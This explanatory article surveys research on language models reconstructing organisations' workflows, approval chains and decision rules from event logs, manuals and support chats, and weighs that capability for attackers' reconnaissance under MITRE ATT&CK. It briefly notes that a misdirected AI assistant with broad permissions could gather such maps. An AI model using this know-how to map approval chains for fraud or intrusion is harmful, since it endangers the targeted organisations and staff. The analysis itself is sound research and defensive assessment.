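# AI reconstruction of an organisation's workflows and approval chains, and its value for reconnaissance

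## What workflows and approval chains are, and the traces they leave

Organisations do most of their work by routine. A purchase, a refund or a request for a new laptop goes through much the same steps each time, and someone has to approve it at certain points before it can continue. Software records many of these steps, and people mention others in emails, manuals and job advertisements. Anyone who collects enough of these traces can reconstruct the routine. Analysts in a field called process mining have long done this, usually for the organisation itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the same records and many less orderly ones. An attacker planning a fraud or a break-in also has reasons to want the result.

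An AI system can reconstruct the usual order of steps in an organisation's workflows fairly well from the traces they leave, if the records are full. It reconstructs exact rules, rare exceptions and who really holds authority less well, and most outsiders have only scraps of the record. A map of these workflows plausibly helps an attacker, and some known attackers have gathered parts of one, but very few tests cover the whole path from traces to map to successful attack.

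### Four things an observer might reconstruct

A *workflow* is the series of steps an organisation repeats to handle one kind of case, such as a purchase or a refund. An *approval chain* is the set of people or roles who must consent, in order, before a case can proceed. A *decision rule* is a condition that determines which branch of a workflow a case follows, such as an amount limit. An *access path* is the set of accounts, permissions and systems through which someone can reach a resource.

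Knowing one of these does not give you the others. A finance director may have the authority to approve a payment but no login to the system that releases it, while a junior clerk who cannot approve payments has the login. An observer who has worked out the approval chain knows about the director but may not know about the clerk. Practice also drifts from the written procedure. The manual may require two approvals, but on most days the second person signs whatever the first has signed. Anyone who rebuilds a workflow has to decide whether to describe what people do or what the manual requires, because the evidence for the two comes from different places.

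The tidiest trace is an event log. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, describe each event as an activity that belongs to a particular case and happened at a particular time. It may also include who performed it, along with costs, customers or locations. A log with names in it already provides part of an approval chain, and sometimes the step labels are enough to identify the approving roles. Berti, Schuster and van der Aalst (2023), in *Abstractions, Scenarios, and Prompt Definitions for Process Mining with LLMs*, worked with a public log of travel-expense claims whose step labels include the role that acted (administration, pre-approver, supervisor or budget owner). Anyone who can open that log can list the approving roles without any analysis.

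### Where the observer stands

The public can see what the organisation and its staff publish. The American non-profit MITRE lists several such sources in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods. A company's own website may name its departments and give the roles and contact details of key employees. Social media may add the locations and interests of staff, and other sites report hiring and contracts. That is enough for a rough organisation chart, but the public seldom sees a case, meaning a dated record of one purchase as it moves from desk to desk.

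A customer sees individual cases, but only their own and only from the outside. They know what the form asked for, how long the answer took, whether the matter was referred upwards and the reason given for any refusal. A supplier is in much the same position, knowing when an order was placed and when it was paid. Customers can also come back and compare how two refund requests that differ only in the amount are handled, which a brochure would not let them do.

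An employee, or a thief with an employee's password, can read the organisation's own descriptions of its workflow. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2018) lists policies, procedures and work schedules among the things an intruder may find on shared platforms such as SharePoint, Confluence, Slack and Microsoft Teams. In the SolarWinds compromise, one of the cases it cites, the group known as APT29 read victims' internal wikis for information on products, services and business operations. Some organisations also leave such repositories open to every user by mistake. A single account still gives limited access, because few employees can open the finance system's log, even though most can read the purchasing policy.

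Then there is the AI assistant with connections to company mail, files, calendars and ticket systems. How much it can see depends on whose permissions it works with. If it borrows those of the person asking, it reaches no record that the person could not have opened, but it can go through thousands of tickets that nobody would ever sit down and read. If its builders gave it a broad account of its own, it may reach records that no single employee sees side by side, and so may anyone who manages to misdirect it. (This follows from how permissions work; it is not a measured result.)

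An observer's position limits what can be reconstructed, and a better model only partly overcomes that limit. A capable model can fill gaps from what it knows about other companies, and it will often guess right, but the guess may be wrong about this company.

### Ten purchases

Suppose a company's log holds ten purchases. Seven of them went from request to manager approval to order to payment. In the remaining three, finance approved as well, after the manager and before the order. Now count, over all ten, how often each step came immediately after another:

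| Step | Next step | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Manager approval | 10 |
| Manager approval | Order | 7 |
| Manager approval | Finance approval | 3 |
| Finance approval | Order | 3 |
| Order | Payment | 10 |

A *directly-follows graph* has one arrow per row, labelled with the row's count. Berti and colleagues give a real example from an Italian municipality's handling of traffic fines, in which the creation of a fine is followed directly by its dispatch 103,392 times and by a payment 46,952 times.

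The small graph shows that every purchase went through the manager and that finance never acted before the manager did. It doesn't show which arrows each case followed. This doesn't matter when there is only one fork. But if the company paid some orders by card and others by invoice, there would be a second fork further down, and an observer would have to check the individual cases to learn whether the purchases that went to finance were also the ones paid by invoice.

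Suppose the log also records amounts, and the largest purchase without finance approval was 8,900 while the smallest with it was 12,400. A limit between these two figures would explain why three of the ten purchases went to finance and the other seven didn't. If amount had nothing to do with it, the chance that the three finance cases would be the three largest is 1 in 120, so the observer has decent evidence that amount matters, or at least something that goes along with it. The log doesn't show the exact limit, because it contains no purchases between 8,900 and 12,400. The limit may well be 10,000, since companies often choose round numbers, but 9,000 or 12,000 would fit the log equally well.

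More cases narrow the gap. If amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 and the limit is near the middle, the expected distance between the nearest purchases on either side of the limit is about 3,600 with ten cases and about 400 with a hundred. More cases are less helpful for checking whether amount is the real condition. Perhaps finance reviews every new supplier, and new suppliers happen to send larger bills. The 1 in 120 figure also holds only for an attribute the observer picked beforehand. Someone who tries dozens of attributes on ten cases has a fair chance of finding one that separates them by luck.

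Exceptions are the hardest part to see. Imagine that 2% of purchases take an emergency route that skips the manager. If cases are independent of each other, the probability that a log of *n* cases contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{n}$$

which is 18% for ten cases and 64% for fifty. To reach 95% the observer needs 149 cases. A supplier with three orders of their own has about a 6% chance that even one of them went that way. Emergencies also tend to come in bunches, so a log from a quiet month may well contain none. And a single sighting proves that the route exists without revealing what opens it. For that an observer would want several examples, and at 2% five examples take 250 cases on average.

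Documents can describe rare procedures better than logs, which mainly show what happens every day. An emergency route that hardly ever appears among the logged cases may have its own paragraph in the purchasing manual, where anyone with an internal account can read it. A manual may cover whatever someone once thought important enough to write down, whether or not it still happens.

### Process discovery before language models

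Building a model of a workflow from recorded cases is called *process discovery*. It predates ChatGPT, and by 2019 the literature contained over 100 algorithms for it, according to Syring and colleagues. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining Tasks* (Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) explains that most process-mining techniques rely on counting how often one activity follows another.

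In outline, such a program groups the events by case, sorts each case by time and counts how often one step directly follows another, as in the table of purchases. Many programs then discard the rarest arrows as probable noise. The program then interprets what remains. If two steps never occur in the same case, they are probably alternatives. If both occur, but in varying order, the order probably does not matter. The program writes the result as a kind of flowchart with strict rules about which sequences it permits.

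*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) includes a small claims-handling log, with 13 events in five cases, that illustrates most of the difficulties of reconstructing a process from a log. In one case somebody checks the documents and then the claimant's history; in another the history comes first. A program will reasonably infer that either order is allowed, though it has only two cases to go on. The fifth case contains only a cancellation, and the log doesn't show whether someone cancelled a claim that had never been created or the system failed to record its creation. The paper describes the real process, the log and the discovered model as three overlapping sets. Parts of the real process never reach the log, and some of what is in the log is error or accident.

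Two consequences matter for reconnaissance. First, *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) notes that some users expect an algorithm to drop infrequent activities automatically and return the main behaviour. This is sensible for a manager looking for delays, but it also removes the emergency route, which might interest an attacker more than all the rest of the workflow. Second, counting neighbours ignores what the steps mean. In an example from Rebmann and colleagues, packaging and invoicing may happen at the same time, but a frequency-based method can mistake them for a fixed sequence. A person would see from the words alone that neither step has to come first, which is one reason researchers turned to language models.

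### How to score a reconstruction

A good model, in the formulation of *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), allows for all the behaviour in the log and not too much beyond it. The names for these two virtues are *fitness* (or recall) and *precision*. Write *L* for the set of distinct routes in the log and *M* for the set of routes that the model permits. The simplest versions that Syring and colleagues define are

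$$\text{fitness} = \frac{|L \cap M|}{|L|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Fitness can also be measured over cases instead of routes, so that a route taken by seven purchases counts more than one taken by three. On most real logs, raising fitness tends to lower precision, and vice versa. Researchers often combine the two using their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is low if either is low.

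*Footprint similarity* compares the order of activities in the reconstruction and the reference. Each gets a table with one cell for every ordered pair of activities, so five activities give 25 cells. Each cell records whether the first activity can directly precede the second, directly follow it, both, or neither. The score is the share of cells that agree between the two tables.

Here are three reconstructions of the ten purchases. Fitness is counted by cases, and the log is the reference for the footprint. One reconstruction has both routes right. Another omits finance approval. The loosest makes finance approval optional and allows it before or after the manager's approval.

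| Reconstruction | Fitness | Precision | F1 | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No finance approval | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Finance approval in either position | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The model without finance approval gets a slightly better F1 score than the model that includes it but is vague about where it occurs. Footprint similarity is the same for both. Yet omitting finance approval is a much worse mistake for someone who wants to know who must approve a large purchase. These scores weight every step equally, and most steps in a workflow are not approvals. A score of 0.84 could therefore mean that a reconstruction has a cosmetic fault or that it lacks the one step that mattered. Footprint scores also need to be compared with chance, since Rebmann and colleagues still got 0.32 when they filled in the relations at random.

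If a manager can return a request for correction any number of times, the model permits infinitely many routes and the simple ratio for precision is undefined. A common solution, used in *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees*, is to replay the log through the model and compare the number of next steps the model allowed with the number that cases took. A "model" that merely lists the routes in the log has perfect fitness and precision, as Syring and colleagues point out, but it is useless for the next case that takes a new route. It lacks *generalization*, the capacity to cover behaviour that is possible but has not yet occurred. Syring and colleagues find no consensus on how to define this quality.

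Nobody can tell from a log alone which routes in a reconstructed model the organisation would never permit. An experimenter can find them by simulating a log from a known process and comparing the reconstruction with the original. An attacker has no known process to compare against. An analyst working on a real company's log doesn't either, but someone at the company may be able to check the result.

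### Reconnaissance, from outside and from inside

Security people mostly describe attacks using the terms of ATT&CK, a catalogue of tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for doing something, and techniques, which are the ways of doing it. The October 2026 version lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of AI-enabled attacks into ATT&CK's categories.

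Reconnaissance is the tactic MITRE defines as gathering information to plan future operations. It joined the main catalogue in October 2020, when, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2020), it and a tactic called Resource Development replaced a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations. Much of the tactic concerns machines, such as their network addresses, software versions and open services. The part relevant to workflows is MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020), which covers the names of departments, the specifics of business operations and the responsibilities of key employees. It lists Kimsuky, a hacking group that collected its victims' organisational hierarchies, as an example.

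Two of its sub-entries come close to describing an approval chain. The one on roles covers key people and the data and resources they can access, which includes some of the access path. MITRE's examples include the group LAPSUS$, which learned a target's team structures in detail. The sub-entry on business tempo covers operating hours and the dates of hardware and software purchases and shipments. Both kinds of information are useful for email fraud, where a false payment request has to reach the right person at a believable moment. The other two sub-entries deal with physical locations and business relationships. None of the four covers the order in which people must give approval or the limit above which another signature is needed. Those details would have to fall under the broad phrase about business operations, so a defender who works through the catalogue entry by entry could easily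 miss them.

In March 2026 MITRE added a technique, *Query Public AI Services*, for attackers who put such questions to a chatbot. The entry mentions research into organisational structures and personnel, and into business relationships that could support a plausible pretext. It establishes that attackers do this, but does not measure how accurate the answers are or how much better they are than what an attacker could find in an afternoon with a search engine.

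ATT&CK uses other names for information gathering once an intruder is inside, though the aim is often the same. Discovery covers attempts to "figure out your environment", and its techniques include listing accounts, finding out which groups have elevated permissions and going through system logs. Reading the company wiki counts as Collection. (The Discovery technique called Process Discovery means listing the programs running on a computer, not mapping business processes.) Here, "reconnaissance" has its wider everyday sense, which includes an intruder reading the purchasing policy to plan the next move.

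Both the evidence available to an observer and the risk of discovery change once the observer gets inside the organisation's systems. An outsider mostly gets names, titles and dates, and has to infer how they fit together, while an intruder may find the written procedure or the log itself. MITRE regards collection from outside as hard to prevent, because it happens beyond the reach of the organisation's controls, and hard to detect for much the same reason. An intruder who reads files leaves an access record, and MITRE advises defenders to check it for accounts that open large numbers of documents, or open repositories they do not normally use.

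## Reconstructing a process from event logs with language models

An intruder who copies an event log still has to work out the process it records. Older discovery programs do this by counting how often one activity follows another, and they would draw the same diagram if every activity name were replaced with a number. A language model also uses the names. Its training text very probably included many manuals and descriptions of office work, so it has learned what "approve purchase order" and "make payment" mean and which usually comes first. It can propose a sensible sequence from an unordered list of such names, without any record of a purchase.

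Researchers call this kind of analysis *semantics-aware process mining*. The names of steps can suggest which ones could happen in either order, and they can also reveal cases that make no sense. Rebmann and colleagues give the example of an invoice for a rejected purchase order, which is wrong however often it happens. A program that flags only rare behaviour would miss it if it happened every week.

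But the model has learned how organisations in general handle purchases. To reconstruct how one particular company handles them, it has to follow the evidence over that general pattern whenever the two conflict, and it doesn't always do so.

### From log to model

Most pipelines start by shrinking the log, which may hold hundreds of thousands of events. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used PM4Py, a process-mining library, to condense each log to a list of routes, with the activity names joined by arrows. The ten purchases described earlier would shrink to two lines. The list leaves out amounts, dates and people unless the analyst adds them, so it can show that finance sometimes approves a purchase, but not the limit that triggers the approval or who gives it.

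The language model then writes a process model in a formal notation. Kourani and colleagues had the language model use POWL, a workflow language in which some steps have a fixed order and others don't. Software converted the result into a Petri net, a diagram with exact rules about which step can happen when. The formality is useful because a program can work out which sequences of steps a Petri net permits, which it can't do reliably with prose.

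Software then checks the result. Some checks concern only the form of the file. In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) ran each generated file through a validator and, if it failed, sent the errors back to the language model for one attempt at repair. A more informative check replays the log through the process model. When the true process is known, researchers can also simulate a log from the generated model and compare it with a log from the true one. Lauer and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that did this for 20 processes.

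An intruder can't make that comparison but can replay the recorded cases on the process model. If the model can't reproduce them, it is wrong about something. Replay is therefore a safeguard against a language model's inventions, but it requires the log, and the experiments below mostly measure what language models produce without it.

### What activity names reveal on their own

Rebmann and colleagues tested how much a language model can tell about a process from the names of its activities, so none of their five tasks includes a log of past cases. In one task, the model is given a single sequence and must judge whether it makes sense. For an application, "register, approve, review" is wrong because the review should come before the approval. In another, the model judges one pair of steps at a time. In a third, it is given the beginning of a case and must predict the next step. In the remaining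 two, it must produce a whole process, in one as a directly-follows graph and in the other as a process tree, a nested notation for sequences, choices, loops and steps that can run in parallel.

The data came from 15,857 process diagrams in the largest public collection. The team set aside a tenth of the processes for testing and made sure that none of them contained a sequence from the training processes. They tested two small open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They ran each model as released, with five or six solved examples in the prompt, and also after fine-tuning, which meant further training on thousands of solved examples of the task being tested.

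Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa (2025), in *LLMs that Understand Processes*, tested two much larger models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion), on the same five tasks. They also trained these models, but only on kinds of task other than the one being tested. For example, a model tested on drawing processes had been trained to judge sequences and predict next steps, but not to draw processes. The table gives the range across the two models in each condition.

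| Task | Random answers | Small, as they come | Small, fine-tuned on the task | Large, as they come | Large, trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a whole sequence | 0.50 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.79 | 0.35–0.56 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Judge a pair of steps | 0.50 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.88 | 0.42–0.59 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Predict the next step | 0.13 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.65–0.87 |
| Draw a directly-follows graph | 0.32 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.71–0.77 |
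| Draw a process tree | 0.32 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.70–0.76 |

(The first three rows use an F1 score averaged over the possible answers, and the last two use footprint similarity.)

Without fine-tuning, the small models judged sequences about as accurately as chance. Fine-tuning made a large difference, and even RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.77 on whole sequences after the same training. Using a larger model without fine-tuning helped little on the judging tasks. Some failures were unrelated to office work, since Llama without fine-tuning often returned irrelevant text when the task called for "true" or "false". Training it on other tasks fixed this but introduced a bias, and Llama then called 89% of the sequences valid when only half were. The low scores in the first two rows may therefore understate what the models had learned about how work gets done.

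The drawing scores may overstate the models' ability. A score of 0.61 is well above the 0.32 for random answers, but an answer with no arrows could score about as high. The median process in the collection has four activities and permits exactly one route. The footprint table for a four-step sequence has 16 cells, ten of which record that neither step directly follows the other. An answer with no arrows would get those ten right and score 0.63. The small models without fine-tuning may therefore have done no better than that, though the fine-tuned ones clearly did.

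A median of one route also means that at least half of these processes have no branches. Branches matter most to someone interested in approvals, because they are where large purchases start to be handled differently from small ones.

Some reference answers are also flawed. One travel-expense process in the collection allows its steps in any order, so someone could accept a payment before verifying the payment details. Fine-tuned Mistral more sensibly put the verification first, but scored 0.2 because its answer differed from the reference. Rebmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the diagrams are not correct processes and that a set of activities can have several acceptable answers.

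Results also varied with the kind of organisation. Fine-tuned Mistral's process trees scored 0.88 for retail and 0.84 for banking, but 0.73 for government, which made up only about 1% of the test set. Pyrih and colleagues found healthcare and software harder than logistics and education, which they attribute to those fields' flexible workflows and frequent ad-hoc decisions. A language model's general knowledge is probably more useful to an outsider where work is routine, as in a warehouse, than where staff decide case by case.

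Rebmann and colleagues define the drawing tasks as finding what *should* happen, regardless of how often recorded cases comply. A perfect score means that the language model has produced the proper process. None of these scores measures whether the staff of a given company follow that process, which matters for reconnaissance.

### Written procedures and shorter logs

An intruder in a company's systems may find a written description of a process, such as a purchasing manual, but no event log. Lauer and colleagues tested how well language models turn such descriptions into diagrams in BPMN, the standard notation for business flowcharts. They ran 17 open models five times on each of 105 descriptions and compared the results with diagrams by experts. Six models produced too few valid files for a useful comparison. Among the other eleven, the share of valid files ranged from 31% to 97%.

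The valid diagrams mostly followed the notation's rules, with average scores between 0.81 and 0.91. Content scores were much lower, between 0.53 and 0.58. They measure how closely a diagram resembles the expert's in wording, structure and the permitted order of steps.

Five consultants with years of experience in process modelling drew diagrams for nine German descriptions and averaged 0.52 for content, only slightly above the 0.50 of the best language model, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Since even experienced consultants got only about halfway to a perfect score, much of the shortfall probably comes from the measure, which can penalise a diagram for using different words from the reference or for going into more detail. Bigger models were not consistently better, and Lauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the 14-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions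 of Qwen3.

For these tests, the researchers picked descriptions that matched their diagrams. A real purchasing policy may be less complete, referring to other documents and leaving out what everyone in the office already knows.

An outsider more often has too little evidence than too much, so it would be useful to know how reconstruction degrades as a log gets shorter. *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction* (Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The study used five simulated logs, each with roughly 240,000 to 350,000 events, from a workshop that schedules jobs on machines. A conventional algorithm built a process model from the first few events, then from progressively more. Llama 3.3 70B explained each process model in prose, and a separate language model instance marked the explanation out of ten against the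 process model from the full log.

The average score across the five logs rose from 4.9 with ten events to 6.9 with a thousand and 7.9 with a hundred thousand. Using the full logs added almost nothing more. Van Oerle and colleagues conclude that a fraction of the log is often enough for an analyst.

For reconnaissance, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because ten events, about 4% of a typical case of 240, were enough for nearly half marks. Under the marking scheme, a score of 4 to 6 means the explanation mentions all the main elements but lacks detail. The score may be this high because the workshop repeats a few activities, or because the judge rewarded prose that merely sounded complete. Writing about another benchmark, Lauer and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge may overlook faults, especially in its own output.

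The marks also cover bottlenecks and suggested improvements, which are of little use to an attacker, and they don't show whether the explanation included the rare routes. Van Oerle and colleagues note that taking the first events of a log can miss behaviour that is infrequent or appears late. A mark of 7 therefore doesn't show that a thousand events are enough to reveal the emergency route.

### When the textbook overrides the evidence

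Kourani and colleagues set out to measure *knowledge-driven hallucination*, in which a language model's output contradicts the evidence in the prompt because the model's general knowledge has overridden it. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) uses a broader term, "faithfulness hallucination", for any output that contradicts or ignores its input or adds things that aren't there. In process discovery, knowledge-driven hallucination typically produces a neat diagram of how companies usually do something, even though the records show that this company does it differently.

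Their experiment used four processes: a sales order with 8 activities, a booking system with 13, complaint handling with 9 and an internal audit with 24. Each came in a standard version and two deliberately strange ones, one reversed and one shuffled. The reversed version runs the steps backwards, so the sales order may begin with a confirmation to the customer and ends with the customer's first enquiry about the product. The shuffled version keeps the structure but swaps the activity names at random. The team prepared a written description and a simulated event log for every version.

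Ten language models then had to write a process model from each description and from each log, condensed as explained above. The prompt listed the valid activity names, so the test covered only the order of the activities. Each model did every task twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with strict instructions to ignore its background knowledge and rely fully on the input.

Software measured each result's footprint similarity to the standard, reversed and shuffled originals. The team counted a hallucination when the input was reversed or shuffled but the result most resembled the standard process. They excluded results that scored below 0.1 against all three originals. With ten models and the reversed and shuffled versions of four processes, each combination of input and prompt could produce at most 80 hallucinations.

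| Input | Hallucinations, ordinary prompt | Hallucinations, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event logs | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the language models fell back on the standard process about a third of the time when a description contradicted it, and about a quarter of the time when a log did. The strict prompt halved both figures. Kourani and colleagues suggest that logs did better because their format leaves less room for interpretation than prose does. Some failures with logs were still complete. Kimi K2, given a sales-order log in which every case ran backwards, returned a process model that matched the standard process perfectly, with a similarity of 1.00, but had a similarity of only 0.11 to the process in the log.

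Some of the remaining results were still poor reconstructions, even though they were closer to the right original than to the others. Under the strict prompt, GPT-4.1 nano rebuilt the standard sales order perfectly from its log but scored only 0.55 for the reversed one and 0.77 for the shuffled one. A log that contradicts the expected process seems to make the reconstruction worse, even when the language model doesn't produce the expected process instead.

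Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest gap. With descriptions and the ordinary prompt, it averaged 0.80 on the standard processes, the best of the ten models, but only 0.33 on the reversed versions and 0.11 on the shuffled ones. The 0.33 combines a perfect score for complaint handling with scores of 0.13 or less for each of the other three processes. The strict prompt raised the average to 0.42 on the reversed versions and 0.22 on the shuffled ones.

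Good performance on familiar processes doesn't show that the language model used the evidence, which matters to anyone relying on such a map. A test on ordinary companies would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro look like the best choice of the ten, when part of its advantage probably came from already having the answer. An attacker who has never worked at the target can't easily tell when the diagram is wrong, because a wrong diagram can still be coherent and show what one would expect.

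Replaying the log against the process model would immediately expose the cruder failures, such as steps in reverse order, because the log wouldn't fit. Kourani and colleagues measured the language models' output without this kind of correction, so a careful analyst would probably get better results from logs than their figures show. Written descriptions can't be checked this way because there is no log to replay, and they also produced more hallucinations than logs did.

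The experiment used unrealistic processes, including ones that run backwards, because it needed conflicts that software could detect reliably. A real company is more likely to depart from the textbook by one missing signature or one extra check. The language model's pull towards the standard version could be weaker in such cases, because a small departure contradicts less of that version. The error could also be harder to detect, because a process model that restores the missing signature would still closely resemble the true process, and this scoring would not count it as a hallucination. The experiment can't show which of these happens. It also covers only four processes, and the paper is a workshop preprint.

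All ten language models date from between August 2024 and July 2025 and have since been superseded. No rerun with models from 2026 has turned up, so the rates should not be read as current. The two models with the lowest marks on LiveBench, a general benchmark, also had the lowest overall averages with the ordinary prompt, but general ability was a poor guide to results among the other eight. The relatively small o4-mini stuck to strange evidence far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model and had a higher LiveBench mark. Researchers were still studying how prior knowledge influences models' reasoning in mid-2026, for example in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

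### If most firms do follow the textbook

Still, if most companies handle purchases in much the same way, a language model that assumes the textbook process will usually be right, and its mistakes will matter little to an observer. Kourani and colleagues write that purchasing, order handling and incident management follow standard patterns across organisations, which is why they chose business processes for the experiment. They don't measure how many firms follow these patterns, though, and no such measurement has been found elsewhere.

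The reply is probably correct in outline, since companies rarely pay for an order before someone has requested it. But an observer who needs only the outline can get it from a book and doesn't need a stolen log.

It is less convincing for a detailed map, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 90% of companies follow the textbook at any given step. Suppose also that the language model always draws the textbook step when the company follows it, and in a quarter of cases when the company doesn't, which was the rate for logs under the ordinary prompt. Then a textbook step on the map is correct with probability

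$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 0.97$$

That is better than the 90% the observer could have assumed without any evidence. If steps are independent, a map with ten such steps is entirely correct about 76% of the time. If the language model instead smooths over every small departure, which the experiment does not rule out, each step is correct with probability 0.9, the same as without the log. The whole map is then correct only 35% of the time, though it would look the same as the more accurate one.

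General knowledge suggests that large purchases need a second approval, but it doesn't include the amount at which this company starts to require one, or the name of the deputy who signs in August. If a language model gives such company-specific details without evidence, they are guesses.

An observer with a log can make better use of textbook knowledge of a process by keeping it separate from the evidence. Rebmann and colleagues propose generating a model of the proper process from activity names and then comparing the recorded cases with it. The company's own rules, or its bad habits, are most likely to show where the cases depart from that model.

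## Inferring decision rules from conversations, documents and system responses

Most observers never get an event log. They may have chat transcripts, a policy document, a screen recording, or only a service that responds to their queries. These sources can contain explicit rules, which a log often lacks. The log of ten purchases didn't show the exact limit for finance approval, but a clerk might tell a colleague in a message that anything over 10,000 goes to finance. The clerk may be wrong, though, or may be remembering last year's rule.

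### Customer-support conversations

In *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025), Choubey, Peng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce had language models reconstruct support workflows from past chats between customers and staff. They used ABCD, a public collection of chats in which people played both roles. Those playing staff had official workflows to follow, so the researchers could compare each reconstruction with the original. They kept 21 kinds of request in which the right response depends on the circumstances.

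One of these workflows deals with customers who say they were billed for something they never bought. The staff member identifies the customer by full name or account ID, then checks for a system error. If there was one, the customer gets a refund. Otherwise, the staff member asks for the customer's membership level (guest, bronze, silver or gold), and the outcome depends on the answer. With two ways to identify the customer and five situations after that, the workflow covers ten scenarios.

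The researchers first used GPT-4o mini, a small model, to reduce each chat to the request, the details exchanged and the steps the staff member took. They then used software to measure how similar these summaries were, and kept the most typical chats for each kind of request. Using a selection worked better than using every chat. GPT-4o did best with 75 chats and Claude 3 Opus with 25. Deliberately choosing varied chats instead made the results worse, because the unusual ones included mistakes by staff. This is a problem for anyone looking for exceptions, since a rare rule and a one-off mistake can look the same in a transcript, and keeping only typical chats removes both.

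Next, the language model wrote an imaginary conversation about the workflow. A "guide" asked what happens if there is a system error and if there isn't, and an "implementer" answered using the chats. The model then wrote the workflow from the chats and this conversation.

Annotators agreed only moderately when they compared ten extracted workflows with the originals step by step (a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So the researchers tested whether following each workflow led to the correct outcome in simulated customer chats. GPT-4o split every true workflow into its scenarios and wrote, for each one, the customer's details, the contents of the company's systems and the correct outcome. One chatbot played the customer while another played the staff member and followed the extracted workflow. A language model judged whether the chat had ended correctly,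 and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human judges (kappa 0.92).

Unlike footprint similarity, this method weights a mistake by its consequences. In the billing example, a workflow that asks for a full name and omits the account ID fails in five of the ten scenarios, while one that gets only the rule for gold members wrong fails in two.

| Model | Human chats, plain prompt | Human chats, question-and-answer | Synthetic chats, plain prompt | Synthetic chats, question-and-answer |
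|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 48.1 | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.2 | 52.4 | 91.4 | 89.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 88.4 |
| o1 | 36.7 | 39.0 | 59.6 | 80.6 |
| o1-mini | 44.2 | 60.7 | 69.6 | 87.2 |
| o3-mini | 57.1 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 67.0 |

(Percentage of scenarios that ended correctly, averaged so that each workflow counts equally.)

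A chatbot that followed the true workflow scored 96.9%, so even a perfect reconstruction would fall about three points short of a full score. With human chats, the best model got a little over 60% of the scenarios right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but some of the difficulty lies in the chats themselves.

A language model wrote the synthetic chats by following the same workflows, and GPT-4o scored 28 points higher on them than on the human chats. An automated check found that 28.6% of the human chats broke at least one step of the official workflow, compared with 2.7% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic collection also contained two chats for every scenario, whereas the human chats may have missed some scenarios. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

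The scoring also treats the official workflow as the truth, so a reconstruction loses marks for leaving out a check that staff regularly skip.

### Where the errors fall

When Choubey and colleagues examined why the extracted workflows failed, they found that models often confused information held in the company's system with information the customer has to supply. In shipping cases, the official workflow has staff ask the customer about the shipping status, but many reconstructions had them look it up. The error occurred with both human and synthetic chats, so the researchers attribute it to hallucination driven by the models' built-in knowledge. Only o3-mini avoided the error.

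Models also dropped alternatives, typically keeping only one when the workflow accepted either a full name or an account ID. They ignored conditions at branches too. For example, their versions had staff ask every customer for a membership level, when the actual workflow required it only if there was no system error.

These faults look small on a flowchart, but they affect the decision rules that determine which facts this shop checks for itself, which substitutes it accepts and when it asks a further question. General knowledge of shops can't supply those rules.

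Models can sometimes recover exact limits from conversations. From chats about returns, GPT-4o with the question-and-answer method recovered a return window of 30 days for guests, 90 days for bronze members and six months for silver, with no limit for gold. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the same chats mostly described only a general check of the purchase date against the allowed period. A model seems more likely to keep such figures if it has to ask about each condition separately.

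Few outsiders have 75 chats about one kind of request, but the company's own support archive contains that many, and the supplier whose software handles the calls may have them too.

One such supplier, Dialpad, has mined its customers' calls for workflows. For *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with about 350,000 real transcripts from ten industries. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the steps staff took in each call, software grouped similar sequences, and the model wrote one workflow for each of the 858 groups. Automated checking reduced these workflows to 130, and human experts accepted 80.

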